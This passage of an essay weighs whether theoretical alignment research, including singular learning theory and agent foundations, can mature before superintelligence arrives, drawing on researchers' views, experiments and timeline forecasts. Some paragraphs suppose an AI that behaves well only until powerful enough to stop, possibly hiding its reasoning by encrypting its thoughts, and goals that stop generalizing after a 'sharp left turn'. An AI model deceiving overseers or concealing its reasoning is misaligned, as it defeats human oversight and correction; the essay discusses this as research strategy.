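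Wentworth had said that physicists are often good at finding a way into the hard problems. One reader suspected that they do well because experiments show them when they are wrong, and pointed to string theory as an example of what happens without them. The reader was also half-tempted, on some days, to think that theoretical alignment work was itself a search under the streetlight, because it studies tidy models that leave out the burdensome details of real systems.

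Adam Shai, who disagrees with many aspects of mainstream alignment research, made a milder point. He wrote that it is easy to fool yourself with beautiful ideas, and that "the test is what you can do with the ideas". He thinks people who dislike the mainstream approach should show that they can do better, partly because trying to convince others is one of the main ways to check your own thinking.

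The best reply to all this is that experiments on today's AI can't settle the question people most want answered, which is whether an AI is honest or behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop. The two kinds of AI could give identical answers in every test. One forum commenter argued that no test of behaviour can definitely rule out the second kind, and that looking inside the AI might not help either if it had encrypted its thoughts.

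The argument seems right about tests, but it doesn't follow that theory would do better. A proof that a superintelligence is safe has to assume something about how that superintelligence works, and somebody has to check the assumption. Another participant in the same discussion thought current systems are useful here, because the kind of superintelligence we get will probably depend on what people are building now.

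Dmitry Vaintrob (2025), in *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?*, finds most of this debate too crude and complains that funders hand out millions of dollars based on slogans such as "theory good" and "theory bad". He has seen theoretical projects that were little more than an excuse for scientists to get AI money for their hobbies. He has also seen people dismiss modest improvements to known techniques as "too much theory". He thinks even good theorists fall into "elegance traps", where they get some promising results and then keep extending their one big programme long after it has stopped producing new ideas or applications.

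Vaintrob does not yet offer the better vocabulary he asks for, but the elegance trap suggests a useful check. Grothendieck's programme would have passed it in the mid-1960s, when it had just produced proofs of most of Weil's conjectures. It is less clear whether the programme would have passed in 1958, when he had a great deal of general theory but no new results about counting points.

### Starting from concrete difficulties

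Some researchers try to get feedback without giving up on the hard problems. Paul Christiano described one way to do this in a comment on Soares's *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). Soares had argued that most research plans avoid the central difficulty. He expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities carry over to new situations much better than its goals do, so an AI that seemed aligned in training could stop being aligned once it became more capable.

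Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), thought this was too vague to guide research. He prefers to find the hardest difficulty he can describe concretely and work on that. ARC's researchers would write down a specific way an AI might become capable far outside its training, such as by learning through trial and error after its release, and ask whether a proposed alignment method would still work. They listed the failures and concentrated on those that known techniques seemed least likely to fix.

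Wentworth objected that this assumes the problem is easy to state. If the hard part is finding a faithful statement of the problem, he argued, then people who work only on what they can already state will automatically fail. Christiano replied that by "concrete" he meant that you can give examples of the problem, say where it will show up, and change your mind if it doesn't, not that you can state it formally. He was happy to look for a deeper principle behind many failures, but said that nobody had yet shown him a set of failures that the sharp left turn explained. Wentworth said he basically accepted this.

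Christiano's method is closer to Weil's contribution than to Grothendieck's. Weil based his conjectures on the known case of curves, and Grothendieck's theory came later. Alignment researchers who want a precise target for a general theory could reasonably look for one in a long list of well-understood failures.

### Singular learning theory

Another approach is to develop a general theory and test it on trained neural networks as you go. Daniel Murfet, the mathematician whose website of notes is called "The Rising Sea", left a tenured post in pure mathematics to do this with singular learning theory. In *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, Lin (2023) credits the theory to Sumio Watanabe, who spent decades exploring connections between algebraic geometry and statistics.

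A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its "loss" measures how badly it does on the training data, and training adjusts the weights to make the loss small. Often, many different settings of the weights do equally well. For example, if a toy model has two weights, $u$ and $v$, and its loss is $(u+v)^2$, raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. If the loss is $u^2+v^2$ instead, it is small only when both weights are close to zero.

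The theory measures this slack. Ask how much room there is, near the best weights, for weights with a loss below some small number $\epsilon$. For $u^2+v^2$ they fill a disc whose area is proportional to $\epsilon$. For $(u+v)^2$ they fill a strip whose area is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. If you make $\epsilon$ 100 times smaller, the disc shrinks by a factor of 100 but the strip by only 10. In general the room shrinks like

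$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda},$$

sometimes with an extra logarithm. The number $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. It is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip, and a lower number means more slack.

Algebraic geometry is relevant because the weights that minimize the loss can form awkward shapes. If the loss is $u^2v^2$, they form two crossing lines. The usual statistical methods fail at the point where the lines cross, which geometers call a singularity.

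Now imagine an ideal learner that starts with many possible weights and shifts its belief towards those that fit the data. After $n$ examples, its belief in the weights around a particular solution is roughly proportional to

$$e^{-nL}\,n^{-\lambda},$$

where $L$ is the loss of that solution. If two solutions have the same loss, only $\lambda$ separates them. With 10,000 examples, a solution with $\lambda = ½$ beats one with $\lambda = 1$ by about 100 to 1, ignoring constant factors. So the learner prefers the solution with more slack. And since the slack depends on the data, it should be possible to change which solution wins by changing the data.

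Real networks don't learn in quite this way, because training follows the slope of the loss downhill. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) say that the link between the two kinds of learning is still a hypothesis, though some evidence supports it.

Their main test used small networks that had to say whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting the brackets. The left-out strings show which rule it learned. A network that checks the nesting rejects them and scores close to 1, while one that counts accepts them and scores close to 0.

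Wang and Murfet estimated how each training string affects $\lambda$ for each rule, and generated more of the strings that seemed to affect the two rules differently. They then trained 100 new networks on each version of the data.

| Training data | An added string might look like | Average score on the left-out strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (none) | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | (()))) | 0.004 |
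| More "almost equal" strings | ))(()) | 0.497 |

Both rules reject the added strings, so the new data could not distinguish between them. Yet all 100 networks trained with the "almost nested" strings learned the counting rule. As predicted, these strings had raised $\lambda$ for the nesting rule and barely changed it for the counting rule.

The "almost equal" strings lowered $\lambda$ for both rules, and more for nesting, whereas Wang and Murfet had expected them to raise it for counting. More networks learned the nesting rule, as they wanted, but not for the reason they expected. They suggest that the changes to the data may have been too large for an approximation that assumes very small ones.

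This is a toy version of the problem with the honest AI and the deceptive one, since the two kinds of network agree on all the training data and differ elsewhere. The theory helped choose between them, which is the sort of practical result Shai asks for. But Wang and Murfet already knew both rules and had example networks that used each, whereas nobody has an honest superintelligence and a deceptive one to measure.

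Results on a larger model are mixed. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They divided it into 144 parts and tested whether switching off the parts with the least slack had the largest effect. On a bracket-matching task, the rankings by slack and by effect had a correlation of 0.64 in the finished model, but the correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

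Ji and colleagues also followed the model through 154 stages of training. When the loss around a part became more sharply curved, that part usually became more important, with a median correlation of 0.51. But much of this was a trend across the whole model, since the correlation was 0.50 when they compared each part's curvature with the typical importance of all the parts. Statisticians could also measure curvature long before singular learning theory, and what the theory adds to it did not pick out the parts that mattered.

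Murfet has since helped found Resolution, a large non-profit for alignment theory that launched in June 2026. It has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the new name of the funder where Dewey worked. Resolution's founders admit that no theoretical alignment non-profit has yet affected how deep learning works at the largest scale. They also say that singular learning theory might provide "the knobs" for controlling what a model learns, but not the right settings. They hope to find those settings with methods such as debate, the subject Wentworth gave to Bob.

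## Is there enough time for this kind of research?

A theory that would solve alignment is of little use if it arrives after superintelligence. The Weil conjectures took 25 years to prove. MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013, so an effort of the same length would end in 2038.

This is only one case, so it can illustrate the timescale but not establish it. It probably understates how long alignment would take, because those 25 years began with a precise statement of the problem, which alignment lacks.

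Most current forecasts fall well before 2038. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly by next year. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), also hosted by Patel, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives a more than 50% chance that AI will be better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts that chance at about 20%, and his median estimate for full automation is 2040.

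A theory that took as long as the Weil conjectures did would arrive two years before Erdil's median date but eight years after Patel's date.

Such forecasts can be badly wrong. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters had expected it in 2035. Errors in this direction leave less time for slow research.

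### Doubts from people who know the work

Benson-Tilsen spent about ten years on what he considers the hard part of alignment. In a comment below his post *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), he imagines people with ancient Greek technology trying to reach the moon. He compares most current alignment research to drawing the moon more carefully by eye. He compares some work on looking inside neural networks to learning to grind stone, which might lead to telescopes and, much later, to useful lenses.

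Benson-Tilsen compares solving alignment to flying to the moon, and most agent foundations work to "mathematicians screwing around". He means this fairly kindly, since the mathematicians would be building towards calculus, which a moon flight needs, but this would take an extremely long time. He thinks there may be another approach, which nobody knows yet, that would solve alignment within 50 years, though even that would miss all of the dates above.

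A Lightcone employee made a similar estimate in another discussion. They credited the field with real progress, including logical induction, but did not think ten years of work was on track to be a clear tenth of what was needed. They put their odds of success at about 25% if they had a hundred years and could build the field from scratch.

One participant replied that the progress would be very good for a normal science with no deadline. They guessed that the total spent on technical alignment and AI governance over 20 years was less than CERN, the European physics laboratory, spends in one year. But they agreed that the lack of time "really kills it". Another participant, from agent foundations, called logical induction a work of genius but thought it was about as valuable for alignment as random philosophy.

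The "tenth" is a gut feeling, and its author wasn't sure it made sense to measure progress linearly. The Weil conjectures are a good reason to doubt that it does, since none had a general proof after nine years and only one remained unproved after nineteen.

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". In early 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, with the aim of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In a poll of most of its researchers a few months earlier, the median estimate was nine years until human-level AI. MIRI kept some alignment research going, but had become more pessimistic that it would succeed unless policy gave researchers more time. One dissenter argued that MIRI was still best at research, and that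 its experience with agent foundations could help regulators.

### Would more researchers help?

Soares doubts that hiring more people would save much time. He says that researchers "stack" if four times as many finish the job in about a quarter of the time, and that alignment researchers don't seem to. Each new person with a promising vision sets off in a new direction. He has tried several ways of getting such people to lead research in the same direction, and failed.

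In his simplest model, every researcher's approach would eventually work, but only after 30 years. The answer then arrives 30 years after the first person started, however many others join. Soares adds that real paths have different lengths, so extra people help a little. To put invented numbers on this, suppose that each path takes between 20 and 40 years, with every length equally likely, and that $n$ people start at once. The expected wait until the first of them finishes is

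$$20 + \frac{20}{n+1} \text{ years}.$$

The research would take one person 30 years, four people 24 years and nineteen people 21 years. If the work could be divided perfectly, four people would need only seven and a half years.

A reader who agreed with Soares said that new and difficult fields usually need 30 to 40 years to mature, and couldn't think of any group that had sped this up. Counted from 2013, that period would end between 2043 and 2053.

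Soares cites Grothendieck as an example of a pioneer who set off in a new direction, but the people who worked together on the Weil conjectures do seem to have stacked, partly because they shared a target. If alignment researchers don't stack, one reason may be that their problem is vague, and a good formal statement might then save more time than many new recruits.

### The case for doing it anyway

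Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise a conference on alignment theory, accepts that theory may come too late or never deliver. He still thinks it is neglected, tractable and potentially crucial. One reader of his post argued that another researcher would add little to prosaic alignment, where many people already work, but could add a lot to foundational research, where few do.

This research is also cheap, because a mathematician doesn't need a large computing budget. David Manheim, who earlier helped classify the arguments for MIRI's research, adds that people who are good at this mathematics are often less suited to experiments on neural networks. Moving them to those experiments would therefore gain less than it seems.

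These are good arguments for some foundational research, but they don't remove the deadline. An extra theorist could contribute ten times as much as an extra experimenter and still be the worse choice if the theory were twenty times less likely to be ready in time. Resolution's $160 million also makes the field less neglected than it was.

Manheim gives two replies to the worry that there is too little time. First, timelines are uncertain, and if they are very short, every approach is likely to fail, so theory should get some credit for scenarios where it could succeed. Second, aligning the first human-level AI differs from aligning a superintelligence. Present methods, together with regulation and human supervision, might keep human-level AI under control for "a decade or even two", and theorists could use that time to prepare for superintelligence.

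A mathematician who works on other aspects of AI safety extended this reply by describing the problems as a series of waves. The first is getting today's chatbots to behave, and people will face each later wave only if they solve the one before it. In the later waves, ordinary intuition may be as useless as it was when physicists began to study atoms and had to rely on mathematics. The mathematician argued that it would be foolish to solve the first three problems and have nothing ready for the fourth.

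The weak point is the time between waves. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and then to make so much progress in a single year that it overtakes experts in all other fields soon afterwards. If that is right, Manheim's decade or two could shrink to months. The case for the later waves is much stronger if Erdil is right to doubt that AI research will speed up so sharply.

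Many people who value theory therefore want to slow AI down. Benson-Tilsen thinks stopping research that makes AI more capable is more important than doing alignment research. Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, told Patel that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

Some company leaders now want to slow down as well. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September 2026, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In November he proposed, among other measures, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. That could help someone who needs to run more tests, but it makes almost no difference to a research programme that needs decades. Such a programme would require something closer to MIRI's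 international halt.

### What AI mathematics changes

The other hope is that AI will do the theory much faster than people can. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, a newsletter issue on AI in science, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis after months of work with the AI model Claude. Torres also reports that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt. Anyone with a precisely stated problem in alignment theory now has a much better chance of getting it solved.

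The same abilities also reduce the time available. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work on anything people can definitely test, including improving AI's ability to build AI. Patel agrees, and thinks AI research may benefit even more than mathematics because AI companies mostly want to know which method works best, while mathematicians mostly want understanding. Inventing topology, for example, mattered more to mathematics than settling any number of isolated conjectures, but in Patel's view the last fifteen years of deep learning have needed little new theory.

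Patel doesn't apply this to alignment, but an AI that is very good at solving well-defined problems and poor at finding new concepts would speed up the building of powerful AI much more than it would help rising-sea alignment research.

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks this is roughly the AI we have. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, which Patel quotes, Ord sees very little evidence that current systems can "ask powerful questions" or find profound new fields. Patel replies that they have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, without being able to do either. This is a good reason to expect rapid progress in AI, but it doesn't refute Ord's point about theory.

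Good concepts are also harder to train for. A computer can check a proof immediately, but it can take a century to find out whether a conceptual breakthrough was a good one, as Patel and the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson discussed in June 2026.

The Riemann proof looks more like Deligne's last step than like Grothendieck's preparation. Alpöge describes it as a descendant of Stepanov's argument for the finite-field version of the hypothesis, which gave $\alpha$ and $\beta$ the size $\sqrt{5}$ in the earlier example. Stepanov's trick is to find a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution accounts for $m$ of them, there are at most $d/m$ solutions.

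Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge had new ideas from a simpler setting and steered Claude towards the right place to apply them. Alpöge and Claude imitated repeated zeros with a chain of known constructions called theta lifts, and Claude came up with the startling length the chain needed. According to a number theorist whom Torres cites, the argument draws on most of the number theory that people had built over the last 50 years.

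At the end of a rising sea, the theorem should look almost obvious. Alpöge and Claude released their proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis as about 17 million lines of computer-checked code, with no readable paper. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page draft guide, written with three AI systems within two days of the announcement. It reduces the main step to thirteen statements that it does not itself prove outright. AI may therefore shorten the work of understanding as well, but for now understanding is far behind proof, which matters if the aim is deconfusion.

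There is better evidence of AI contributing to theory in a smaller result from earlier in 2026. It concerns primitive sets, in which no number divides another, such as 4, 6 and 9. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem about them that Paul Erdős and two colleagues had posed in 1966. It used a set of weights that give each power of a prime $p$ the value $\log p$ and every other number zero. For any number $n$, the weights of its divisors add up to $\log n$:

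$$\sum_{q \mid n} \Lambda(q) = \log n.$$

For 12, the divisors that count are 2, 4 and 3, and $\log 2 + \log 2 + \log 3 = \log 12$.

Jared Lichtman, who had worked on the problem for years, turned the idea into a general method with Terence Tao and several others. In one version, the weights become the probabilities of a random walk that repeatedly divides a number by a prime power. From 12, the walk goes to 6 or 3 with probability 28% each, and to 4 with probability 44%. Every number on the walk divides the ones before it, so the walk can land in a primitive set at most once, which limits how large such a set can be. The method also settled several other conjectures, including a revised form of one that specialists had seen as a "master theorem" for the area.

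In this case an AI found an idea that turned out to be general, but somebody else had posed the question, and people did much of the work of generalising the idea. That is a real contribution to theory, though a much smaller one than inventing schemes.

AI systems have also started to suggest questions about alignment. In the discussion of *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, the mathematician Lionel Levine announced a public collection, Math for AI Safety. It grew out of a survey he was writing for mathematicians. While he worked on it, Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems in eight research areas. Levine hopes that mathematicians will work on them together. It is too early to know whether the problems are good. AI companies also compete for mathematicians, and the post's author thinks it would be much easier to talk people out of jobs there than to direct them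 into technical alignment work.

Christiano told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and that the hope is for AI systems to find the solution while AI progress is speeding up. Somebody would then have to judge what they found. Torres explains that one check on the Riemann proof was whether the formal statement in the code meant the same as the hypothesis mathematicians had in mind. Mathematicians could answer that because they had agreed on the hypothesis long before. For a proof that an AI is aligned, checking that the formal statement matches what people mean by "aligned" would probably be the hardest check.
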